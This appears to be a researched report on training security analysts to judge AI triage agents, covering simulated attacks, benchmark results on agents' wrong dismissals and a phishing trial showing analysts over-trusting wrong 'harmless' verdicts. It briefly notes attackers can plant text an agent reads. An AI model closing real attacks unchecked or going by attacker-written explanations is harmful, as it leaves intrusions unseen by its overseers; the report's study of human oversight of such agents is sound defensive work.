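# Using simulated attacks to train security analysts to judge AI alert triage

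## Security alerts, AI triage and practice on simulated attacks

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work is triage, which means sorting the alerts that detection tools raise when activity may be an attack. SOCs increasingly give part of this work to AI systems. These systems are sometimes wrong, and analysts have to notice when they are. One way to train analysts to do this is to stage an attack on an isolated copy of a network, have an AI system sort the resulting alerts, and ask the analysts to judge its decisions, including its mistakes. The attacker can be a human specialist or an AI system, called an adversary agent. Researchers have run few direct trials of such training, so the case for it rests largely on indirect evidence from measurements of AI triage, experiments on how people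 use automated advice, and research on training in other occupations.

### From a login to a closed alert

Suppose an attacker tries a few common passwords against every account in a company (password spraying) and gets into an accountant's mailbox at three in the morning. The sign-in service logs dozens of failures and one success, all from an unfamiliar address. It sends these logs to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from across the organisation, lets analysts search them and raises alerts. One of the SIEM's rules matches a run of failures followed by a success, so the system adds an alert to the queue.

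A tier-1 analyst picks up the alert. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of work in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*: tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for threats. Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to dismiss it as harmless or escalate it for deeper investigation. Here the analyst might check whether the accountant is travelling, whether she has used this device before, whether other accounts had failed logins from the same address, and whether anyone has since set up an inbox rule that hides incoming replies.

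Alerts often have an innocent explanation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call an alert a "benign trigger" when its rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate in that environment. Only local context, such as the accountant's travel plans, can settle whether the activity was legitimate.

Escalating and dismissing an alert have very unequal consequences. An escalated alert goes to a second person, who can close it if it is harmless. A dismissed alert leaves the queue and, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, may get no further review. If the alert was real, the intruder keeps access to the mailbox until a later step of the attack raises a new alert, a threat hunter finds traces of the attack, or a senior analyst happens to spot-check the closed case.

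### What a triage agent adds

Software has filtered alerts for years, but mostly by a fixed procedure that does not search for missing information. A triage agent is an AI system that gathers evidence on an alert and recommends or makes the triage decision. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a typical agent, which follows an investigation plan, runs and refines log searches, and gives a verdict with a summary of its reasons.

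Microsoft offers a similar agent that covers password-spray alerts like the one above, though Microsoft still labels this part of the product a preview. The agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false alarms, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the activity as malicious. In both cases it attaches a written explanation and a diagram of its steps, and an analyst with the right permissions can change the classification.

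SOCs divide the work between analysts and AI in roughly three ways. The AI may only advise, so the analyst sees every alert with the AI's verdict attached and makes the decision. It may sort the queue, putting likely attacks at the top. Or it may close alerts on its own, so no analyst looks at the ones it dismisses.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested these arrangements on 167 professional analysts, who sorted suspicious emails that Microsoft employees had reported. (Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.) One group had no AI help. A second worked through a queue without knowing that the agent had ordered it. A third had the same ordering and also saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. At the time, the product hid emails from analysts if the agent had judged them harmless. Bono calculated that, under that rule, analysts with the agent would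 find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. He attributed 83% of the gain to the shorter, reordered queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

There is therefore a strong economic incentive to let the AI close alerts by itself. Bono added a second argument, that analysts who saw the agent's wrong dismissals tended to accept them, so showing them dismissals gave little protection. This is a fair conclusion about analysts as they worked in his trial, but it would be weaker if training made analysts better at catching those mistakes.

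Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* recommends an intermediate arrangement: closing an alert automatically when the agent is highly confident that it is a false alarm, and sending it to an analyst when confidence is low or medium. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. A SOC would choose a level for each task according to complexity, risk and how much it trusts the system.

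How a SOC uses the AI's verdicts determines which mistakes an analyst can catch. An analyst who sees every verdict can catch both false alarms and missed attacks. If the AI sorts the queue, a wrongly dismissed attack sits near the bottom, where an overloaded analyst reaches it late or not at all. If the AI closes alerts alone, the analyst sees only escalations and can find a missed attack only by going back through closed cases. An exercise that shows trainees every verdict would prepare them poorly for a SOC where the AI closes alerts alone.

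### Alert load and the use of AI

Published figures on alert load come mostly from surveys that security vendors pay for, and they vary widely. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners by Kohgadai's employer, Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, while a few very large ones pulled the mean close to 1,000. A thorough investigation took a median of about 45 minutes.

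SANS (2025), a security training organisation, found that a typical SOC employs ten full-time staff and runs around the clock. At Kohgadai's medians of 100 alerts a day and 45 minutes per alert, a SOC would need 75 hours of work a day, while ten people on a 40-hour week supply about 57. This comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different organisations. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, gives a heavier example in which 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts.

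Survey estimates of the share of alerts that nobody investigates range from about 28% in Kohgadai's survey to 63% in one by the vendor Vectra AI, reported in Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. An earlier Prophet Security survey put the share at 40%, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs*. These companies sell products meant to reduce the problem they are measuring, and respondents may not all mean the same thing by "uninvestigated". In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter.

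*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 security professionals used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had them in a defined SOC workflow. The vendors Horizon3.ai and Dataminr each sponsored an edition of the survey. Kohgadai reported that 40% of SOCs were running AI and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. The earlier Prophet Security survey reported a higher figure, 55% already using AI, probably because it covered only companies with more than 1,000 employees, mainly in the United States, and counted "some form of AI". Together, these surveys suggest that AI is an established part of the work in something over a third of SOCs, and that individual analysts use it informally in many more. Google's agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, according to the company's count in TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review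 from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 57% required a human to review every verdict before the alert was closed, and 40% had senior analysts spot-check a sample. No respondent gave the AI full autonomy. The protection from human review depends on how well people do it, and Crowley warns of confident, well-formatted output that nobody has the expertise to challenge.

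### Mistakes by the AI and mistakes by the analyst

A triage agent can fail in two directions. In a false dismissal, it dismisses an alert that belongs to a real attack, for example by putting the accountant's 3 a.m. login down to a business trip. In a false escalation, it escalates an alert that is harmless, because the accountant really was abroad. (Vendors' terminology can confuse here. When Microsoft's agent labels an alert a "false positive", it is calling the alert a false alarm; the label does not mean that the agent made an error.)

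How often an analyst meets either mistake depends on the base rate, the share of alerts that belong to real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The share was nearly 12% among the emails in Bono's trial, presumably because employees had already picked them out as suspicious. At a base rate of 0.01%, 10,000 alerts contain one real alert. An agent that wrongly escalates 1% of the harmless alerts will send analysts about 100 of them along with the real one, and an agent that dismissed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time.

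The same arithmetic explains why analysts learn this judgement so poorly from ordinary work. If an agent dismisses one in ten attack alerts, an analyst who reviews 100 verdicts a day would see one false dismissal per 100,000 alerts, or about one every 1,000 days. That one-in-ten rate is within the range of 3.1% to 70.2% that Tsegai and colleagues measured across different designs. Real attacks raise alerts in bursts, so the false dismissals would be less evenly spaced than this average. An analyst who accepts one may also never find out, since nobody reopens the case. In a simulated attack, analysts can face several false dismissals in an afternoon and see the right answers at the end.

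Over-trust means accepting an AI verdict when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. If nothing in the SIEM contradicts a wrong verdict, accepting it is bad luck rather than over-trust, because better judgement would not have helped. Under-trust means rejecting, or needlessly rechecking, verdicts that are right. This takes up analysts' time, and a SOC that rechecks every verdict saves no work by using an AI agent.

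Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it slightly differently, as over-relying on an automated system even in the face of contradictory information. Under both definitions it is a habit, whereas over-trust occurs on a particular alert. An analyst who never looks past the agent's summary always shows automation bias but over-trusts the agent only when the summary is wrong.

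Research on automation distinguishes two kinds of error that result from the bias. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not point it out, as when the agent silently closes the alert for the real intrusion and nobody notices. An error of commission occurs when a person follows a wrong recommendation without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, as when an analyst disables the travelling accountant's account on the agent's recommendation alone. Approving the agent's wrong written verdict of "harmless" has features of both, because the agent has failed to flag the intrusion and has also given a wrong recommendation.

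*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies on automated and decision-support systems in general, found complacency, a related lapse of attention, in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. An exercise will therefore not necessarily help just because it includes an AI.

The training aims to teach analysts to decide, for each verdict, whether to accept, check or overrule the AI. Much of this skill is choosing what to check. If the agent dismissed the login because the accountant was travelling, an analyst can test the whole argument by looking at her calendar or her earlier logins. Practitioners already ask for this skill. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told SecurityWeek that analysts need to understand when to trust AI and when to question it. His remark is evidence of demand for the skill,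 but it doesn't show whether exercises can teach it.

### Forms of simulated attack

Security teams practise in several formats, which differ in how much of this skill they can exercise.

| Format | What happens | What a trainee can practise |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range session | The trainee uses working security tools on an isolated copy or simulation of a network | Searching the logs and testing an AI verdict against them |
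| Attack emulation | A person or program repeats the known steps of real attackers | Recognising the alerts that each step raises, provided that someone has to judge them |
| Joint attacker-defender exercise | Attackers and defenders compare notes as the attack proceeds | Finding out which alerts belonged to the attack and why somebody, or the AI, dismissed them |
| Tabletop exercise | Participants talk through a written scenario | Settling who may overrule the AI and when, with no evidence to search |
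| Competition | Teams solve security puzzles or defend systems for points | Technical skill under time pressure |

The formats overlap, since an emulated attack can run on a cyber range, with or without a human attacker taking part. The range has the clearest advantage for practice in judging AI verdicts because it gives trainees logs to search, which they need to overrule an agent on good grounds. Designers also control what happens on the range, so they can record which activity is an attack (the ground truth) and compare every decision with that record afterwards.

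Competitions are less suited to training analysts in alert triage than they may appear. In the common capture-the-flag format, as Tsegai and colleagues note, success means solving a challenge and recovering a flag. Players therefore know there is something to find. An analyst working through a queue of alerts has to dismiss most of them correctly and still recognize the few that are real attacks.

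Many SOCs already have part of what this training needs. Crowley found that roughly 94% of SOCs run or outsource red-team exercises (specialists attack the organisation to test it) and purple-team exercises (the joint exercise in the table). The survey did not establish how many of these exercises include a triage agent.

### Training analysts and testing agents

The same range and simulated attack can be used to train analysts or to test an AI agent. In training, the agent's behaviour is part of the exercise, which is meant to improve the analyst's performance. A test evaluates the agent itself, and any humans who take part provide a comparison. Product descriptions and papers often use similar language for both.

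Simulated attacks are already used to train and test AI. Cloud Range, a company that runs cyber ranges, launched its AI Validation Range in 2026. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* describes an environment with licensed security tools, generated network traffic and a library of automated attacks. An analyst would need nothing more for practice, but the range's stated purpose is to train and attack AI agents, uncover their failures and compare them with human defenders. The benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built includes no analyst. Mohsin and colleagues used two years of exercises between attackers and defenders to train an AI assistant, which then helped analysts on a simulated range. In Kohgadai's survey, 32% of the AI users said that they check the AI by benchmarking verdicts against labelled data or red-team exercises.

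Testing shows trainers which mistakes an agent tends to make. But an agent that does well in testing may give analysts no mistakes to practise on. The agent in Bono's trial made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so he had to write wrong verdicts for it before he could observe how analysts responded. Training designers can solve the same problem with seeded errors, which are mistakes by the triage agent that they put into the exercise on purpose.

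## The mistakes AI triage makes

Many triage agents now run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model chooses a search, a program runs it on the logs, and the results return to the model as text. The agent can make a mistake at any point in this loop, and an early mistake often spoils the later steps. Most evidence about these mistakes comes from tests on recorded or simulated attacks, and very little comes from working SOCs.

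### How an agent investigates an alert

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes an experimental agent that starts with the alert and an overview of the surrounding network logs, including the number of events, the detection rules that fired most often and the most common addresses. The model then picks searches from a list of four, may write one more itself, and adds a keyword search of the plain-text logs. A separate call to the model summarises the results, and a final call uses that summary to classify the alert as malicious, benign, uncertain or in need of more investigation. Alerts in the last category go through the loop again, but only once. This procedure gave significantly more accurate verdicts than asking the same model directly.

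Even choosing where to search takes judgement. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests agents by having them query security logs to answer questions about an attack. In one example, an agent looking for suspicious sign-ins and inbox rules first lists the available tables, then looks for the ones that cover email. In the case of the accountant's mailbox, an agent that opened only the sign-in table would miss the rule that hides incoming replies.

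*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes how an agent handled a real alert at a university SOC. A device on the university's network had contacted a server that attackers were thought to control. The agent found the traffic in the logs and looked up the server's domain on VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 security scanners had flagged it. It then traced the traffic to an internal address, and from there to a device and its owner. The agent reported that the device was probably compromised and recommended isolating it. An analyst would have needed five separate tools to collect the same evidence.

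Some agents add a final step and review their own decision before reporting it.

### Where the steps go wrong

An agent can give too much weight to the alert itself. Another alert at the university warned that someone might be using a function called REVERSE to disguise an SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request. The agent accepted the rule's description, found a bad record for the sender's address on VirusTotal, and called the alert malicious. An analyst then told it to read the traffic. The request was for an image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. The agent's instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, include inspecting web traffic and not relying too heavily on VirusTotal. Unless the researchers added those instructions after this mistake, written instructions may not be enough to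 prevent it. Banstola and colleagues tested only eight tickets, using an agent they had built themselves, so the case doesn't show how common the mistake is.

Searches fail in less visible ways. The agent may use the wrong command, look in the wrong place or search for evidence that nobody logged. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on a system for tracing attacks through logs, found that missing log data was one of the main causes of failed investigations. It also found that very broad searches can lead a language model away from the question it is supposed to answer.

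An AI that searches well can still misinterpret the results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to investigate simulated incidents, some of which involved port scans (probing a machine for open services). Weaker models identified whichever address had sent the most traffic as the culprit, while stronger ones checked for the pattern of a scan. Summaries can also cause mistakes. In the agent that Eilertsen and colleagues built, the final model call receives only the summary, so details missing from it cannot affect the verdict.

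Mistakes also accumulate. In tests by Jajodia and colleagues, the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident but got every answer right in only 8 of 25 incidents. Claude and the second-best model, GPT-5, failed most often because later answers depended on an earlier wrong one, and next most often because of wrong commands. Invented evidence was a leading cause of failure only for three less capable models.

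The same agent may also handle the same case differently from one run to the next. Jajodia and colleagues ran two older models three times on each incident, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and found that the models did not always use the same commands. One wrong command could change the outcome, so this variation makes it harder to stage a particular mistake for trainees.

These models did much better at triage when somebody had already found the evidence, which an agent in a SOC has to find for itself. Jajodia and colleagues gave them 135 alerts, each with a file of the relevant network traffic. GPT-5 judged 98% correctly in one set of 100 alerts and 97% in another of 35.

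### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH that includes the search for evidence. They replayed four days of recorded logs containing a multi-stage attack through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. The agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding records, and had to dismiss or escalate the alert without seeing the correct answer.

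They compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same model (GPT-4.1) and the same search tools:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and uses each result to choose the next.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own decision and may revise it.
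- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes and answers a set of checking questions, and may then revise its decision.

All five approaches dismissed a large share of the 225 attack alerts. Direct-Prompt did best but still dismissed 91 (40.4%). Self-Consistency dismissed 122, and CoVe dismissed 158 (70.2%) while processing more than six times as much text as Direct-Prompt. At least one of the five approaches escalated 199 of the alerts, so the evidence was usually available. Tsegai and colleagues therefore went through the records of all 6,235 investigations to see how the agents had reached their decisions.

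The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records and 98.6% when none did. For Direct-Prompt, the rates were 27.6% and 80.0%. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals followed investigations that found no records.

An empty result shows only that a search found nothing for its particular terms and time window. Dismissing alerts after empty searches can still look successful because most alerts are harmless, and 937 of these dismissals were correct. But 18.4% of them were wrong. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so an alert dismissed after empty searches was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

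Further searching did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty results. On the 120 attack alerts for which both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they escalated similar numbers (79 and 85, respectively). ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often found no records. These are correlations, and alerts with few related records may be harder to judge, but the pattern was similar in four of the five approaches.

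Self-review made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and turning 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. It mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false escalations rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 changes, it had found no new records and reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. CoVe corrected 25 mistakes and turned 132 correct decisions into wrong ones. It withdrew many correct escalations, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

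Finally, the agents investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though a dismissed alert may never be checked again. The number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two. Four of the five approaches made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert. CoVe, for example, averaged 1.68 before a dismissal and 2.55 before an escalation.

### AIDA, a redesigned agent

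Tsegai and colleagues designed another agent, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to correct these habits. *CORTEX* (2025) had already divided triage among several specialised agents and reported far fewer false escalations than with a single agent. AIDA divides the work among four components:

- The Strategist chooses the searches and commits to a proposed verdict.
- The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
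- The Adversary challenges the proposed verdict. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning.
- The Judge makes the decision or asks for another round of searches.

The Judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier approaches. Nearly all the extra escalations were justified, since 18.0% of the alerts belonged to the attack and only about 12 escalations were false. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost roughly 11 cents.

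In one case, a mail account had seven logins in three minutes from an address inside the company. The Strategist proposed, with a stated confidence of 0.95, that an intruder was using a script. The Adversary challenged this, pointing out that the records contained no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. In the main test, it overturned the Strategist 31 times and was right every time.

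All 31 of those reversals prevented false escalations, so the debate between the components cannot explain why AIDA missed so few attacks. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone missed 4 of 54 attack alerts, and so did the full system. Adding the Adversary and Judge cut false escalations from five to one. Most of the improvement in catching attacks probably came from the Strategist's searches and instructions. It is instructed to try other terms and time windows when a search finds little, and not to assume an alert is harmless because supporting events are missing. AIDA averaged 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one.

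Most analysts would also have missed some of the remaining alerts that the AI missed. Three of the seven came from log lines that differed from those of harmless activity only in the time and a process number.

### How far the ALERT-BENCH results apply

The main test used a single scenario, and nearly all of its attack alerts came from reconnaissance (early probing of a target) against web servers. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules, without any searching, would have missed five attack alerts and produced no false escalations, a better result than AIDA's. In an ordinary SOC, harmless faults would also trigger such rules.

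AIDA's instructions also suit this kind of attack. They include a note that, in reconnaissance, the alert's own content may be the only evidence, and Tsegai and colleagues adjusted them using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. However, AIDA also performed well in a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. It missed one because the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, although the request was part of a large scan, and neither the Adversary nor the Judge detected the gap.

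The choice of model also matters. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did as well as GPT-4.1 when it ran AIDA, while Llama 3.1 8B caught fewer than one attack alert in ten. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may search better. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to current products. The behaviors behind those rates are more useful to a trainer, because an analyst can look for them in any agent's record.

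Attack alerts are also much rarer in real SOCs than in this sample. AIDA wrongly escalates about 1.2% of harmless alerts, so in a real SOC its false escalations would far outnumber the real attack alerts.

### Fewer false alarms, but lost attacks

ALERT-BENCH counts alerts, but one attack usually raises several, so wrongly dismissing one alert does not necessarily hide the attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counts both alerts and attacks in a simulated company whose network was modelled on Google's published designs. In a two-day run, detection software found 39 attacks and passed each alert to a language model with up to 25 related events. The model could close the alert or leave it for an analyst.

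The model removed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to around 3. It also closed many alerts in which it could see part of an attack. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, closed 31 of 59 such alerts, and the larger Gemini 4 closed 21. This left 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert under flash-lite, and 12 under Gemini 4. A SOC that looked only at its own workload would have seen the drop in false alarms but not the attacks it was missing.

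Letting Gemini 4 run its own searches helped a little. When it could search, it closed 18 of 46 attack alerts and missed nine attacks, but it let through more than nine false alarms a day.

Every event the models cited was in the material, so these mistakes came from judging real events harmless. An analyst who confirms only that the cited events exist would miss them. Missing context made the judgements worse. When Canale removed the tables that link people, devices and services, the share of all attacks that reached an analyst fell from 30% to 21% with flash-lite, and false alarms did not fall.

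Canale also tested a policy that let flash-lite close an alert only if the model stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the detection software had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. Wrongly closed attack alerts fell from 31 to 17 and lost attacks from 17 to 11, while false alarms rose to 7.3 a day. A rule like this depends on the model's stated confidence reflecting how likely it is to be right. A small model that Canale trained for triage stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because that number appeared in all its training examples.

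Attackers can write some of the text that an agent reads, so an innocent explanation in an alert needs support from a separate record.

### What an analyst can check

Analysts can find signs of most of these mistakes if they can see the agent's searches and results as well as its explanation. The agent at the university SOC stores every tool call with the investigation, and AIDA keeps a running record of its evidence, proposed verdicts and challenges. But access to the evidence may not be enough. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested how analysts use AIDA's record, and the analysts in Bono's phishing trial tended to accept wrong dismissals. The table applies the checks to the accountant's 3 a.m. login.

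| Mistake by the agent | What to check | In the accountant's case |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on the rule's name or an address's reputation | Whether the original event matches the description | Read the sign-in records to see whether they really show many failures and then a success |
| It treats an empty search as proof | Which terms, period and logs the search covered, and whether it could have shown an attack | See whether the search for failures on other accounts covered the hours before the login |
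| It mistakes a failed search, or a gap in the logs, for an empty result | Whether the search ran without errors and the SOC collects those logs | Confirm that the SOC records changes to inbox rules |
| Its summary leaves out a detail | Whether the raw results contain anything that the summary omits | Look for a new inbox rule among the results |
| It builds on an early mistake | The first fact on which the rest of the argument depends | Confirm that the travel booking is for the accountant and for that night |
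| It reviews its decision without new evidence | Whether the review added any records | Disregard a note that the verdict "passed verification" if no search followed the first decision |
| It dismisses the alert after a thin investigation | What positive evidence shows that the activity was harmless | Look for earlier logins from the same device or hotel network |
| It reads a real event as harmless | Whether the event would look any different in an attack | A correct password fits both explanations, because the attacker had guessed it |

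Asking the agent for its verdict again is a weak check. When Canale repeated the triage with the same model and the same evidence, all 169 verdicts stayed the same, including the wrong ones. But a new search can find evidence that the first investigation lacked.

A search that returns nothing needs the most care, because the analyst has to work out what it could have found. Suppose the agent dismissed the accountant's login after searching for failed logins on other accounts and finding none. The search covered the ten minutes after the alert, but the attacker had tried the other accounts earlier that night. The analyst can rerun the search over a longer period. The analyst can also quickly test the search by running it on the accountant's own failed logins, which raised the alert. If it doesn't return even those, it is using the wrong log, field or spelling, and its empty result is not evidence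 about the other accounts.

An analyst who has time to recheck only a few dismissals should start with those where every search the agent ran returned nothing. These made up about a third of the wrong dismissals by the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH, and they are easy to find in the agent's search record.

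## How analysts respond to an AI's verdict

Checks like these catch mistakes only if analysts run them, and an analyst who already believes the verdict has little reason to. The best evidence on what analysts do comes from Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, which recorded professionals' decisions with and without the agent's verdicts. A field study at a university SOC also recorded decisions, but had no independent record of which were right. Interviews show what practitioners worry about, which may differ from how they behave.

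### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono recruited the 167 analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to classify 25 emails as malicious or harmless. The control group of 52 worked through the emails in random order. Another 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and short written reasons, and began with the emails it had called malicious. The remaining 59 also began with those emails, but did not know that the agent had set the order. All three groups could open the same evidence, including screenshots, the text of the email, its links and cleaned copies of any attachments.

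Analysts who made an honest effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They got four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, because a missed attack harms a SOC more than a false alarm.

Bono added two errors to each queue, since the agent had made none of its own. For the false dismissal, he took a malicious email, changed the verdict to harmless and attached the kind of reason the agent gives for harmless mail. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, came with the agent's explanation of a genuine one. The other error was a false escalation, a harmless email presented as one the agent had flagged as malicious. Bono checked that the false reasons did not obviously contradict the emails.

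He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the malicious verdicts and about 95% of the harmless ones were correct. Their queues matched these figures exactly, with one error among five malicious verdicts and one among 20 harmless verdicts. The analysts therefore had good reason to expect a false dismissal.

The table shows how often analysts reached the same decision as the agent. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how often analysts would have agreed anyway.

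| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| Malicious, wrongly (false escalation) | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Harmless, wrongly (false dismissal) | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly dismissed, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst received only one such email, so these figures correspond to about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The wrongly dismissed emails were about as hard to detect as the other malicious emails, of which the control group missed 18%. Most analysts could recognise the attack from the evidence in the folder, so the higher miss rate among those who saw the verdicts was due to over-trust in the AI.

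Still, 54% of the analysts who saw the AI wrongly dismiss an attack overruled it. When an email was in fact harmless, a "harmless" verdict cut false alarms from 35% to 14%. The verdict made analysts more inclined to answer "harmless" whether or not the email was. Signal-detection analysis can separate this shift from a change in their ability to recognise attacks.

### Why "not rubber-stamping" applies only to malicious verdicts

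Bono reports that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". Analysts who saw a malicious verdict agreed with it only slightly more often than the control group would have by chance. They also spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.) Verdicts that an email was harmless had a much larger effect on analysts' decisions.

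One plausible reason is that the two verdicts call for different checks. A malicious verdict usually points to something specific that the analyst can look at, such as a link to a fake login page. A harmless verdict is a claim that nothing is wrong, so the analyst has no single item to check and no obvious point at which to stop looking.

Even for malicious verdicts, the evidence is weaker than Bono's wording suggests. About 30 of the 56 analysts who saw a false escalation accepted it, and about 25 of the 52 in the control group made the same mistake without the AI's verdict. By a rough calculation, these results are consistent with a true effect of between 13 percentage points fewer mistakes and 25 more. The trial did not detect over-trust in malicious verdicts, but it was too small to rule out a substantial amount.

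The order of the emails may explain part of the difference on false dismissals. Analysts who saw the verdicts met the false dismissal in a run of 20 otherwise harmless emails, and may have become less watchful. In the control group, malicious emails could appear anywhere. Order may also explain some of the extra time spent on malicious emails, because those emails came first, while analysts were still getting used to the task. Comparison with the group that had the same ordering without the verdicts could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report that group's agreement rates.

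The seeded errors may also differ from an agent's real ones. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents that search logs often dismiss attacks after searches that return nothing, but the analysts in this trial received a complete folder and ran no searches. Bono also had to build his errors from emails that the agent had classified correctly. The malicious emails that an agent gets wrong are probably harder for people too, so analysts might catch fewer false dismissals in practice.

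On the other hand, the participants make the result more convincing than most research on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many studies that found the bias used online crowd workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing work like their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. Bono's participants were professionals with a financial reason to be accurate, and many still accepted the wrong verdict.

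Analysts with less than a year in the job found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than analysts with more experience. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. He does not report whether experience affected how often analysts accepted a false dismissal.

### Whether people should review dismissals

Bono, who was testing his employer's product, concluded that analysts should not review the emails it dismisses. The trial's rates can be used to test this conclusion. Suppose the agent dismisses 1,000 emails and 50 of them are malicious, which matches the 95% accuracy figure that Bono gave the analysts. The table shows how each group would do on these emails, based on the rates at which it caught malicious emails and raised false alarms in the trial. Bono did not run this comparison.

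| Who reviews the 1,000 dismissed emails | Malicious emails caught, out of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who do not see the verdicts | About 41 | 332 |
| Analysts who see the verdicts | 27 | 133 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Trusting the agent too much makes analysts' review less effective, but analysts who see its verdicts still catch more than half of the attacks it dismissed. At the average times in the trial, their review would take about 31 hours, or a little over an hour per attack found. Analysts without the verdicts would need about 40 hours and would find 50% more attacks, but they would also raise two and a half times as many false alarms, each of which takes additional time afterwards.

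The choice also affects how many attacks the SOC catches overall. If the agent finds 80% of malicious emails and analysts review only those, Bono's figures imply that 70% of all malicious emails would be classified correctly. The control group, which had no AI, reached 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated a drop of 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection. But the estimate is too imprecise to show that, and the drop is larger than the 3 points his research question gave as an example of an acceptable difference. If analysts also reviewed the dismissed emails with the verdicts visible, the total would rise to about 81%.

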